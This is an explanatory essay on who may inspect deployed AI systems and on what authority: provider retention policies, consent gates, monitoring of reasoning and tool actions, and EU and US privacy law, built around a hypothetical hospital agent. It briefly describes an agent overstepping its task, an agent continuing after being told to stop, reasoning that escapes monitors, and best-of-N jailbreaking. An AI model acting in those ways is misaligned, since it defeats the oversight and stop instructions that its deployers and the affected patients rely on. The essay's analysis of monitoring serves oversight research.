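# Consent and authority in the inspection of running AI systems

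## What it means to inspect a running AI system, and who is involved

Inspecting a running AI system means examining its inputs, outputs or actions, or the records and internal data it leaves behind, after an organisation has deployed it. Companies inspect systems to catch misuse and faults, and auditors, regulators and police sometimes want to inspect them too. Much of the material consists of other people's words and private affairs, so an inspector needs authority to see it, which may come from consent or from another source.

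In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, to sort referral letters and book appointments. The agent uses an AI company's model and runs on a separate cloud company's computers. One night the AI company's safety software flags the hospital's account because a series of requests asked about weaknesses in a patient-records system. A thief may have the hospital's password, the hospital's security staff may be testing their own defences, or the agent may have gone beyond its task after a badly worded instruction. The conversations and the log of the agent's actions would probably show which explanation is right, but both contain patients' names and diagnoses, which raises the question of who may look at them.

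### The parties and what each can see

The AI company is the provider, which develops the model and offers it as a service. The cloud company is the host. The hospital is the deployer and also a customer, since it has a contract for the service. The clerk who types to the agent is the end user. Patients appear in the letters but never use the system. The outside auditor, the regulator, the police and the courts are less directly involved. One company can fill two roles, as when a provider runs its model on its own machines. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration pointed out in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that a deployer can also become a developer if it fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains the finished model further for its own purposes.

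NTIA also explains that no single party can easily do the whole job, because developers have privileged knowledge of the model while deployers know the setting in which it acts. In the hospital case, the provider may recognise an attack pattern from other customers' accounts, but only the hospital knows whether its security team had planned a test that night.

Providers differ in what they keep by default. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, keeps abuse-monitoring logs of business customers' traffic for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as possible fraud. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reports that Google's standard period is 90 days, with a 60-day period for certain powerful models. Staff do not necessarily read the conversations a provider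 keeps. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, but its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example after a flag, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

The host may see less. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a "zero operator access" design with exceptions for particular models. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it keeps all traffic for up to 30 days so that automated systems can search it for abuse. Even when the model is the same, which company handles the hospital's patient data can depend on which product the hospital bought. According to Anthropic's *API and data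 retention*, AWS is the data processor (the company that handles personal data on the customer's behalf) for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, while Anthropic is the data processor for Claude Platform on AWS.

The deployer sees whatever it logs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to retain the logs they control. Commercial tools can also let an employer review its staff's activity over a long period. For example, Anthropic makes transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines available to the customer organisation for six years by default, or for 30 days if the organisation has enabled Anthropic's arrangement for US health data.

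An end user normally sees only their own conversation, not the logs or the deployer's standing instructions to the model. A patient sees nothing and may not know that the system exists. Auditors, regulators and police also start without access and must get their material from a party that holds it.

### The layers of a system that an inspector can examine

In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, names four places to look: a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its actions on the outside world, and the messages that agents send one another. An inspector of a commercial service can also use billing and usage records, ordinary conversations, and the system's configuration. Each source reveals something different about the system and intrudes on privacy to a different degree.

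| Layer | What it reveals about the system | What it exposes about people |
|---|---|---|
| Usage metadata: account, time, model, amount of text | Surges, odd hours, a change of model | Who worked when, and how heavily they used the system |
| Prompts and responses | What users asked for and what the model answered | Patients' details, employees' questions, confidential business |
| Visible reasoning: text the model writes on the way to an answer | How the model reached a step, and sometimes what it planned | The same details again, plus guesses about people that never reach the answer |
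| Tool actions: files opened, commands run, messages sent | What the agent did, whatever text it produced | The records it opened and the people it contacted |
| Internal activations: numbers the model computes while processing text | Signs of processing that do not appear in the text | Information about the conversation, in a form that takes technical work to read |
| Weights and configuration: the model's learned numbers, its instructions, permissions and filters | Which model is running and what the deployer set it up to do | Usually little about individuals, but a good deal about companies' trade secrets |

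Metadata can reveal sensitive content, which weakens the common compromise of letting inspectors see it freely. OpenAI separates customer content from "system data" such as billing and usage statistics, but its abuse logs also hold metadata that classifiers derive from the content. A "self-harm" label beside a named account reveals a great deal about the user, even to an inspector who never reads the conversation. Anthropic tells health customers that patient information typically appears in file names and message metadata as well as in messages. If a clerk uploads a file with a patient's surname and "HIV results" in its name, an inspector who sees only the file name learns at least that the patient was tested for HIV.

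Visible reasoning has appealed to inspectors because it can show an agent's plan before the agent acts on it. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that several of the properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. As one measure of this, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For the best earlier model, the equivalent figure was about six minutes of the student's time.

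Tool actions are the more direct evidence of what happened. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) observes that it is now common to have a second AI model review an agent's actions, its reasoning, or both. The deployer may hold the full record of those actions. When Claude operates a computer, for instance, the customer's environment stores the screenshots, and Anthropic does not. The hospital could then reconstruct what the agent did overnight in more detail than the provider could.

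Only a company that runs the model can capture its activations. Ansari looked for one such record, a log of which parts of a model each request uses, and found no major provider that offers it to customers. OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate results on its machines for up to 24 hours to avoid recomputing them. The model computes these results from the conversation, so they deserve the same care as the conversation's text.

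Weights and configuration matter when inspectors doubt the deployer. Ansari's adversaries include a deployer that lies about which model it is running, and no number of chat logs would reliably expose that lie. Weights can also raise a separate privacy problem if the hospital fine-tuned the model on patient records, because the model may have memorised some of them.

### Consent, notice, contract and legal power

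A person consents to an inspection when they agree to it and had a real chance to refuse. Notice is information that an inspection is or may be taking place, and it does not give the recipient a choice. A contract binds the organisations that signed it, so a single signature can authorise inspections for years. Legal power comes from a statute or a court order and applies even if a party refuses.

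All four can be relevant to the same conversation. The hospital has signed the provider's terms, the clerk has seen a notice on the login page, a court could order the hospital to hand over the log, and the patient has agreed to nothing. The hospital's signature commits the hospital but does not count as the patient's consent, whether or not the law requires any.

In practice, companies often present a contract term as a choice. When Claude Fable 5 came to Amazon's cloud in June 2026, customers had to select a setting named "provider_data_share" before using the model, and AWS treated the selection as an explicit instruction to retain the data and share it with the model's maker. Companies can also give notice where a reader might expect them to seek consent. OpenAI reserves the right to start retaining and reading flagged content from customers who had an exemption, where this is reasonably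 necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises these customers written notice in advance but does not promise to ask for their consent.

A consent gate is a rule or technical lock that prevents an inspection until a named party agrees. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working one, on a platform where scientists use AI agents at a shared computing facility. The facility's operators always receive usage counts, but they receive prompt text and the details of tool actions only from users who have opted in. The software asks for consent with no answer preselected, lets users change their minds, and treats an unreadable setting as a refusal. The collecting software also strips the content from any record that lacks a consent mark, so an outdated setting in a session that is still running does not let text through. Here the end user decides, but a gate can instead name the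 deployer, in which case the end user's wishes count only as far as the deployer heeds them.

Three basic arrangements follow from who can say no.

In an inspection as of right, the inspector may look regardless of what the customer prefers. For example, OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and retains suspected cases for human review under every privacy setting it offers. The law also requires it to report apparent cases.

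When inspection is a condition of use, the customer must accept it or go without the service. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention and review for its most capable models. Many customers in regulated industries resisted the rule, and Anthropic has since modified it for some of them. Customers under the rule can limit its reach by turning on retention for one workspace, a separate compartment of their account, and leaving the others unchanged. A hospital, for example, could use a new model to search medical literature and keep patient letters on an older one.

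When inspection requires the customer's agreement, the provider's staff see no content unless the customer hands it over. OpenAI previewed a system of this kind in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its staff receive only a safety signal, which is a short automated notice of the kind and severity of suspected misuse. If the customer is a hospital, the hospital's staff would read the flagged conversations and decide whether to share them, perhaps to appeal against a suspension. If the hospital's security chief sent the flagged requests, that same person may be in charge of investigating them.

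The arrangements can coexist in one service, with usage metadata open to the provider as of right and the conversations behind a gate.

### Zero data retention and misuse spread over many requests

Many organisations with confidential data have sought a contract term called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not keep prompts or responses after answering. Anthropic defines its long-standing version this way. Under the strictest setting on Amazon's cloud, AWS writes nothing to durable storage and also shares nothing with the model's maker.

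Zero data retention (ZDR) limits what the provider keeps, but the model still has to process the text, and automated classifiers can still check each request. Anthropic retains the classifiers' results even for ZDR customers. If a classifier flags a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, so the conversations people are most likely to want to inspect are also the most likely to be kept. ZDR does not cover some features, including file storage and batch processing, and in most cases nothing stops a customer from using them by mistake. A hospital may not need ZDR, because Anthropic's arrangement for US health data permits retention with encryption, access controls and audit logs.

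Under ZDR, a check on one request cannot take earlier requests into account. Suppose someone at the hospital's account asks which version of a records system has a known flaw, an hour later asks how the flaw works, and the next day asks for a script that tests for it. A hospital technician might send any one of these requests, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in. If they were split between two stolen accounts, even a full transcript of one account would not show the pattern.

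Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. If one variation in a hundred works and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A checker that keeps no record of earlier requests can't connect these attempts and may miss any that succeeds, whereas one with a month of stored traffic can detect 300 near-copies from one account.

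The same limitation applies to credential theft and to faults in the agent itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports cases of stolen customer credentials, which are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. OpenAI adds the case of an agent that carries on after its user has told it to stop, which a monitor can detect only if it has both the instruction and what came after it.

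These are the companies' own accounts, and neither announcement includes a figure for how much misuse the companies caught only by linking requests. Still, OpenAI was selling ZDR when it conceded that its existing checks judged each interaction alone, so the admission was inconvenient. The reasoning also holds without the figures, since software cannot compare a request with others it has already discarded.

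Monitoring across sessions therefore requires storing their content, or at least traces of it, but the provider's employees do not need to be able to read what is stored. The hospital can hold the data, or encrypt it with keys that only the hospital controls, while software compares the sessions. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. Remote attestation is a signed proof from the hardware of which software is running inside the TEE.

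## Deciding whether an inspection should need consent

Requiring consent lets one party stop an inspection. Encryption and isolated hardware can reduce what a provider's staff see, but somebody still has to decide whether the hospital, or its clerk, may refuse. The decision is hard because the people an inspection would expose are often not the people it might protect.

### Reasons to require consent

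People tell chatbots things they might otherwise tell only a doctor or a lawyer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that such conversations deserve the same level of protection as medical and legal ones. They do not have it now. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and interfaces of five consumer chatbots and found nothing resembling professional secrecy. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, and only Google's Gemini warns users of this on screen.

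However, some exceptions to professional secrecy apply whether or not the patient agrees. Canadian law, for example, requires doctors to report suspected child abuse. Altman's proposal also has exceptions. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and OpenAI might pass threats to life or plans for a massive cyberattack to human reviewers. The comparison with doctors therefore supports strict limits on who reads a conversation, but not an absolute veto. The hospital case has a further difficulty because the secrets are the patients', but the hospital would give or refuse consent.

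Autonomy is a separate reason to require consent, and it applies even to conversations that contain no secrets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, says that AI built into phones and computers should never access encrypted conversations unless the user has opted in. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, make a similar recommendation for AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps. They add that meaningful consent is complex because it has to cover the other members of a group and remain valid as circumstances change.

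A right to refuse does little for people who can't use it. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, describes providers' opt-outs as complex and often ineffective. It also describes a divide between enterprise customers, who can obtain zero data retention, and people on cheaper plans, who accept training on their data in exchange for access. Requiring the customer's consent to an inspection would leave that divide in place. It would protect the hospital managers' choice but give the clerk no more say than before.

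Monitoring may also deter legitimate use. EFF expects people to hold back from asking about abortion pills, safety at protests or how to leave an abusive partner. The law professor Robert Diab, in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, expects users who fear a police report to change what they say or stop talking. There is little direct evidence. A researcher writing in Tech Policy Press reports that some study participants who learned that their social media use was being observed posted less often and expressed fewer emotions, but the study did not involve chatbots. In *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey of more than 1,000 people by the marketing site Exploding Topics, 65.8% said privacy concerns would not make them use AI less, though they might be more careful. Monitoring may therefore affect what people ask AI more than whether they use it. Requiring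 the customer's consent would not fully solve this. If the customer is a hospital, for example, a clerk who does not know what it agreed to has reason to be careful either way.

Stored logs create dangers unrelated to the original inspection. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, argues that any company holding readable user data will eventually receive government requests for it. OpenAI reported 71 such requests in the second half of 2024, about twice as many as in the first half. Google received so many warrants for the location history of everyone in a given area that it stopped storing the data for Android users. Civil cases can require broader disclosure. The second part of Christakis's study (June 2026) describes a federal court in Manhattan ordering OpenAI to give opposing counsel twenty million conversations in a copyright case, most of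 them from people with no connection to the dispute.

Consent does little to reduce these dangers, because they come from storing logs. A thief or a court can obtain a log as easily whether or not the hospital agreed to it. Refusals help only by reducing the number of logs. Keeping logs for less time would help every customer, including those who never thought to refuse.

The last argument concerns power. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a duty to report users to the police would encourage companies to watch them more closely, and that the same standard could spread to email and stored documents. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view of what companies owe their users, arguing that developers have a duty to know about harms they could detect, as a fiduciary (a person bound to act in another's interest) would. Yet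 it accepts the point about power, acknowledging that a developer can meet this duty only by building the ability to observe users more closely.

The same paper also replies to the argument from power. A developer may legitimately limit what it must know by choosing a design to protect privacy, but it evades its duty if it chooses the design to avoid knowing. A consent gate could serve either purpose, and a company that preferred not to look could use "the customer declined" as an excuse. The paper proposes review by outsiders who have no commercial tie to the developer, can see its monitoring systems and cost models, and may publish what they find.

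### Reasons not to require it

The people at risk from misuse are often neither customers nor users. TechSpot reports a case in Palm Beach County, Florida, where police say a user told ChatGPT more than once about plans to hurt a former girlfriend. OpenAI contacted the FBI, and local police then identified the woman. A consent gate would have required the user's consent, or perhaps nobody's, but not hers. The hospital's patients are in the same position if a thief is using the agent to look for weaknesses in the system that holds their records.

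Inspection does not reliably protect third parties, though. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the suspect's account months earlier, and employees had discussed it. The company banned the account but did not tell the police, because the activity fell short of its threshold for a credible and imminent threat. Diab notes that the police already knew about the suspect's mental-health crises and had once seized firearms from the home, whereas OpenAI had only the text of the chats. The case shows how hard it is to judge a threat from text alone. It does not support a veto over inspection, because OpenAI was free to read the chats and would have had no text to judge if the user had been able to refuse.

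A second objection is that the person whose consent is needed may be the suspect. If the end user must consent, a thief with a stolen password gets to decide. If the deployer must consent, a dishonest deployer can refuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* (June 2026) names state-sponsored espionage and data extortion among the reasons for retaining requests, and people running such campaigns would not agree to retention. Defenders of consent can reply that providers should ask when the customer signs up, before there is any suspicion, and hold the customer to the answer. That works for an honest hospital that later has something embarrassing to hide, but not for a customer who planned to do harm from the start.

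### How refusal changes who is monitored

If malicious customers refuse monitoring more often than honest ones, they make up a larger share of the unmonitored group than of all customers. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000 customers, 10 of whom are malicious. All 10 decline monitoring, and so do 198 (20%) of the 990 honest customers. The provider monitors the remaining 792, none of whom is malicious. Of the 208 unmonitored customers, 4.8% are malicious, compared with 1% of all customers.

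A perfect detector would find no malicious customer among the 792, and the provider could truthfully say that its monitoring had found none. Any alarm about a monitored customer's intentions would be false.

Refusal would give the provider only weak grounds for suspicion. A customer who refuses is almost five times as likely to be malicious as the average customer, but 198 of the 208 who refuse, or 95%, are honest hospitals, law firms and the like. The grounds become weaker as more honest customers refuse. If half of them did, only 2% of the unmonitored group would be malicious. Similarly, Knodel and colleagues argue that encrypted messaging protects journalists and dissidents better when everybody uses it, because using it then doesn't single them out.

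The result depends on who the attackers are. If thieves also steal the credentials of 10 honest customers, chosen without regard to whether they agreed to monitoring, on average 8 of the 10 will be monitored. The hospital may be one of those 8, and would probably welcome the alarm. Voluntary monitoring can therefore catch break-ins and faulty agents at honest organisations even if it never catches a customer who intends harm.

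It also depends on what customers lose by refusing. In June 2026, for example, AWS blocked requests to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from customers who had not enabled data sharing. Suppose such a rule halves refusals in both groups, so that 5 malicious and 99 honest customers decline. The malicious share of the unmonitored group is still 4.8%, but the group is half the size and has no access to the strongest models. The detector now has a chance to catch the 5 malicious customers who accept monitoring.

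| Case | Malicious users the provider can monitor | Honest customers unmonitored | Malicious share of unmonitored accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing is free | 0 of 10 | 198 | 4.8% |
| Half of honest customers refuse | 0 of 10 | 495 | 2.0% |
| Thieves also use 10 honest customers' accounts | 8 of 20 | 196 | 5.8% |
| Refusing has a cost | 5 of 10 | 99 | 4.8% |

The penalty for refusing inspection falls mainly on honest customers, who may not accept it for long. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Anthropic relaxed its retention rule less than three months after launching the models, and a month after OpenAI announced its safety-signal system. A provider will find it hard to penalize refusal if a competitor offers similar models without the penalty.

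### Compromises between a veto and no say

One compromise makes inspection compulsory but lets the customer influence its scope. Under Anthropic's June policy, customers could not refuse retention for the models it covered, but eligible customers could add their own encryption keys and logs showing who had gained access. Reviewers' tools prevented them from copying or exporting conversations. Christakis proposes further controls for consumers, including separate settings for safety, analytics and training and, where feasible, notice when a conversation goes to a human reviewer. This approach avoids the selection problem because malicious customers stay in the monitored group. However, it needs a minimum scope, because if the hospital could exclude the agent's tool actions, an inspector might read every conversation and still miss the attack. Notice may also have to wait until an investigation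 ends, since immediate notice could warn a thief.

Another compromise is to let a legislature decide for everyone. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, objects that American companies alone made the safety decisions in the Tumbler Ridge case, with no Canadian regulator able to scrutinise them. Unlike individual consent, legislation gives potential victims a say, because they can vote too. The result is better described as legal power with democratic backing than as consent, since a user who opposed the law has not agreed to it. That power needs limits of its own. Geist would start with published standards for escalating a case and annual figures on disclosures to the police. Others have suggested that companies report to an independent commission staffed by threat assessors instead of directly to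 the police. Diab thinks this could reduce over-reporting, but objects that the commission would still depend on companies continuously scanning private conversations.

The third compromise allows automated scanning without consent but requires consent before a person reads anything. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a suitable first stage for some cloud customers, in which software retains and inspects particular logs only when a high-precision test indicates a specific kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that encryption and confidential computing can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. Diab's objection also applies here, since using software to interpret private speech is still a form of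 surveillance, although most users would not have a person reading what they write.

If people need consent to read what the software flags, the suspect decides whether anyone may read it. Altman's proposal avoids this problem by allowing human review of the most serious cases without consent. A provider could also restrict the account based on the automated result and let the customer share the conversation in order to appeal. If the customer refused, the restriction would stay in place. This seems the most workable version for business customers, although a false alarm would force an innocent hospital to choose between losing the service and showing patients' records to the provider. It also helps less when the danger lies outside the service, since closing an account would not have warned the woman in Florida.

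### What users expect and accept

*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment, with 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Each participant then read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their conversations, and rated how appropriate the sharing was from 0 to 100. The recipient, purpose, type of conversation and safeguards varied at random.

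Participants rated the sharing of conversations almost the same whether people were asked for consent or only informed. The difference was 0.37 points and not statistically significant. Telling people nothing lowered the rating by 4.15 points compared with asking them. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.03 points. The purpose of the sharing made no significant difference, even when it was fighting terrorism. The estimated rating was only about 41 in the baseline scenario, in which a hospital received anonymised conversations with consent, so consent did not make the sharing acceptable to the average participant.

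Tran and colleagues asked about sharing data with other organisations, and people may feel differently about a provider scanning for attacks on its own service. Their sample had a higher share of men, Democrats and college graduates than the US population. Still, the results suggest that secrecy bothers users more than the lack of a formal choice, which favours inspection with clear notice over undisclosed inspection.

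In practice, many users do not have that notice. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults in June 2026 found that only 25% knew that law enforcement could subpoena AI chats. It also found that 43% knew none of six listed facts about how companies store, review and disclose chats, including that employees can read them. Only 14% mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and offers its own AI chat service, so it has an interest in these findings. Attitudes at work may be more relaxed. In the Exploding Topics survey, only 22.2% of people who used AI at work were uncomfortable with the idea of their employer overseeing it.

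Canadian polls show support for both privacy and intervention. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Canadians' Perspectives on Governing AI Chatbots* (2026), a representative survey of 1,454 people, 79% were concerned about chatbots violating privacy. A month after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadians whether the law should require AI companies to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics (*Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents*, 2026). Of those asked, 32% wanted reports even when the activity was only potentially illegal, 45% only when it was illegal, 9% opposed any requirement, and 15% were unsure. El Shennawy's *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence* (2026) found 77% support for mandatory reporting among readers of a Canadian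 business publication, but those readers chose whether to take part.

The Angus Reid pollsters did not ask respondents whether they would accept a company examining their own chats, which is the step that matters most here. A company cannot report only illegal activity unless it first examines conversations closely enough to tell what is illegal.

### Questions to ask about a particular case

The arguments favour different answers for different inspections, even within one service. These questions help to separate them.

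1. Who could be hurt if nobody looks? If the answer is the hospital alone, its refusal deserves great weight. If patients or strangers are at risk, its refusal should not end the matter.
2. Could the person who gives or refuses consent be the suspect, or answer to the suspect? If so, someone else should decide, such as a different officer of the hospital or an outside body.
3. Is the purpose safety, or something else such as training or product improvement? The risk to third parties justifies overriding a refusal only for safety.
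4. What is the least intrusive step that would answer the question? In the hospital case, asking whether the security team had scheduled a test might settle the matter before anyone opens a conversation.
5. Would the inspection create a store of readable text that does not exist now, and when would the company delete it?
6. What happens to a customer who refuses? If nothing happens, the inspector should expect malicious customers to refuse. If the customer loses an essential service, its agreement is closer to a condition of use than to consent.
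7. Who outside the company can check that these answers are true?

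## Finding out whose permission the law requires

The law may require consent for an inspection even if the provider thinks none should be needed. It may also allow an inspection without consent if the provider has another legal ground and tells people what it is doing. European privacy law protects everyone whose information appears in a conversation, while American wiretap law mainly protects the people taking part in it. A provider with customers in both places may therefore need permission from different people in each place for the same scan.

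### European Union: choosing a legal basis

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person. This includes storing a chat or scanning it with software, even if no employee monitors the software. Each use needs a legal basis from Article 6, and consent is only one of the options.

Another basis is that the use is necessary for a contract with the person concerned. The hospital's contract with its AI provider does not qualify, because neither the clerk nor the patients signed it. Even a consumer's own contract with a chatbot company may not be enough. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in its 2019 guidelines on online services that monitoring customers to prevent fraud is likely to go beyond what is strictly necessary to perform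 a contract.

A company can also rely on a legal obligation, but only one that EU or member state law imposes. Obligations under its own safety policy or an American statute do not qualify.

Safety monitoring therefore usually rests on legitimate interests. The provider must identify a lawful interest, either its own or someone else's, and show that it could not protect that interest with less data. It must then weigh the interest against the rights of the people in the conversation. The GDPR's preamble lists fraud prevention and network security as examples, and the safety of a possible victim can count too. An automated search for stolen credentials should pass this test more easily than an employee reading a random sample of chats. If people object, the provider must stop using their data for monitoring unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Public authorities can't use this basis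 for their official tasks, so a public hospital would have to rely on a task that the law assigns to it.

Consent is a poor legal basis for safety monitoring. Under Article 7(3), people must be able to withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, so a thief using the clerk's account could switch the scan off. The provider also cannot switch to legitimate interests if the consent it relied on turns out to be invalid, according to the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on consent. A provider that intends to scan even if people refuse should tell them about the scan instead of asking for consent.

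The controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, needs the legal basis. A processor that only follows the controller's instructions does not need its own. If the hospital tells the provider to look for stolen passwords, the hospital is the controller and its legal basis covers the provider's work. If the provider scans to enforce its own usage policy, it is probably a controller for that scan, regardless of its label in the contract, and needs its own legal basis.

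### When consent is valid, and why an employee's is weak

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. When people can use a service only if they consent, Article 7(4) requires regulators and courts to take "utmost account" of whether the service needs the data. The EDPB gives the example of a photo-editing app that works only if users share their location for advertising. A chatbot company with an "agree to monitoring or leave" screen has a similar problem. If the service can run safely without the monitoring, the consent is doubtful because users had to give it to get access. Otherwise, the company has a good argument for relying on legitimate interests, which do not require consent.

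Employees have even less freedom to refuse, since they may fear for their jobs. The EDPB therefore considers consent the wrong basis for most uses of employees' data. It allows exceptions where refusing has no consequences, such as when a film crew films part of an office and anyone who does not want to appear can sit at an equivalent desk elsewhere. A clerk who must use the hospital's agent to do the job has no such alternative. German law allows employees' consent slightly more readily, for example where the employee benefits, but it also requires courts to consider how dependent the employee is.

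### Health, religion and other sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR sets a stricter rule for data that reveals health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life and a few other matters. A company may not use such data unless one of the article's exceptions applies, and legitimate interests is not among them. The exceptions include explicit consent, healthcare, legal claims, and a substantial public interest set out in law. Conversations with chatbots often contain sensitive details mixed with other data. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that if a company collects a mixed set of data as a block, one sensitive item can bring the whole set under the prohibition.

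The hospital can probably use the healthcare exception if the people who read its data are under a duty of secrecy. It is less clear which exception would allow a bank or a consumer chatbot company to search generally for misuse. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, widened a permission to process sensitive data, but only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its preamble suggests that providers which keep control of their systems could use reporting channels to prevent sexual deepfakes, but says these channels must comply fully with privacy law. Sensitive data is therefore the weakest point in the European case for monitoring without consent. A provider can reduce the problem by searching for narrow signs of attack and quickly discarding everything else, but it would still need an exception to process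 sensitive data.

### The deployer's duties under Article 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them. This category covers listed uses in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, as well as certain safety-related products. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must keep the logs the system generates automatically, where they control them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If they find a serious incident, they must immediately tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

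Article 26 also requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, but it does not let the workers refuse.

These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because the July amendment postponed them. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Many workplace systems will never fall under Article 26. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in the listed sectors is high-risk. In banking, the list includes systems for judging a person's creditworthiness but excludes those for detecting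 financial fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules*.

Once Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies, deployers will be able to rely on legal obligation as their GDPR basis for processing personal data, at least for the monitoring and logs the article requires. Article 26 does not give the provider's staff permission to read conversations. A deployer could comply even if the provider retains no data, as long as the deployer keeps the required logs itself.

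### United States: one party's consent, and the exception for service providers

The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. The federal Wiretap Act forbids intercepting the contents of a communication in transit unless one party has agreed in advance. That exception does not apply if the interception is meant to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as invasion of privacy). If a hospital's clerk types to the hospital's own agent, consent from either the clerk or the hospital would normally satisfy the federal rule.

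A second exception covers providers of communication services acting in the ordinary course of business. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, a dental patient complained about calls that had gone through RingCentral, a phone service that transcribes and analyses conversations with AI. Some courts ask whether a provider needs the interception to deliver its service, while others accept any legitimate business purpose. The judge found that RingCentral passed even the stricter test because its AI-powered phone system could not work without intercepting calls, and that training its algorithms on the calls was at least incidental to the service. The judge dismissed the case again on 24 July, as Busch reported in *U.S. judge dismisses lawsuit against DSO*.

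An AI provider could reasonably argue that it too must scan for abuse to run its service, but the argument would be new in some respects. The patient did not dispute that RingCentral was a communication service, whereas a company whose model answers employees' questions might not be one. The judge also distinguished earlier cases in which Google and Facebook had allegedly scanned private messages to target advertising, a purpose separate from delivering the messages. A provider that scans for stolen passwords is closer to RingCentral, unless it also uses the results to sell products, which would bring it closer to those earlier cases.

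The Wiretap Act does not generally apply to reading a log after the conversation has ended. Another federal law, the Stored Communications Act, lets a service provider look at messages stored on its own system, but limits when services open to the public may pass the contents to others. They may do so with the consent of the sender, the recipient or, for some services, the subscriber. Courts have not settled how the Act's categories, written in 1986, apply to AI chat services. Separate rules govern warrants and other demands from police.

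### California: everyone in the conversation

Several states require every party's consent. Of these states' laws, plaintiffs have used California's Invasion of Privacy Act most often against AI tools. As Bleicher and Landis (2026) explain in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, section 631 prohibits unauthorised interception of communications in transit, and section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on confidential communications without the consent of all parties.

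A party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it, so many cases depend on whether the AI company counts as a third party. WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025) describes two approaches. Some courts treat a vendor as an extension of its customer, like a tape recorder, and therefore not as a third party. Others treat it as a third party if it is capable of using the conversation for its own purposes. In *Valencia v. Invoca*, a company's software recorded customer calls and turned them into reports and searchable transcripts. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, report that the court applied the capability test in November 2025 and let the case continue.

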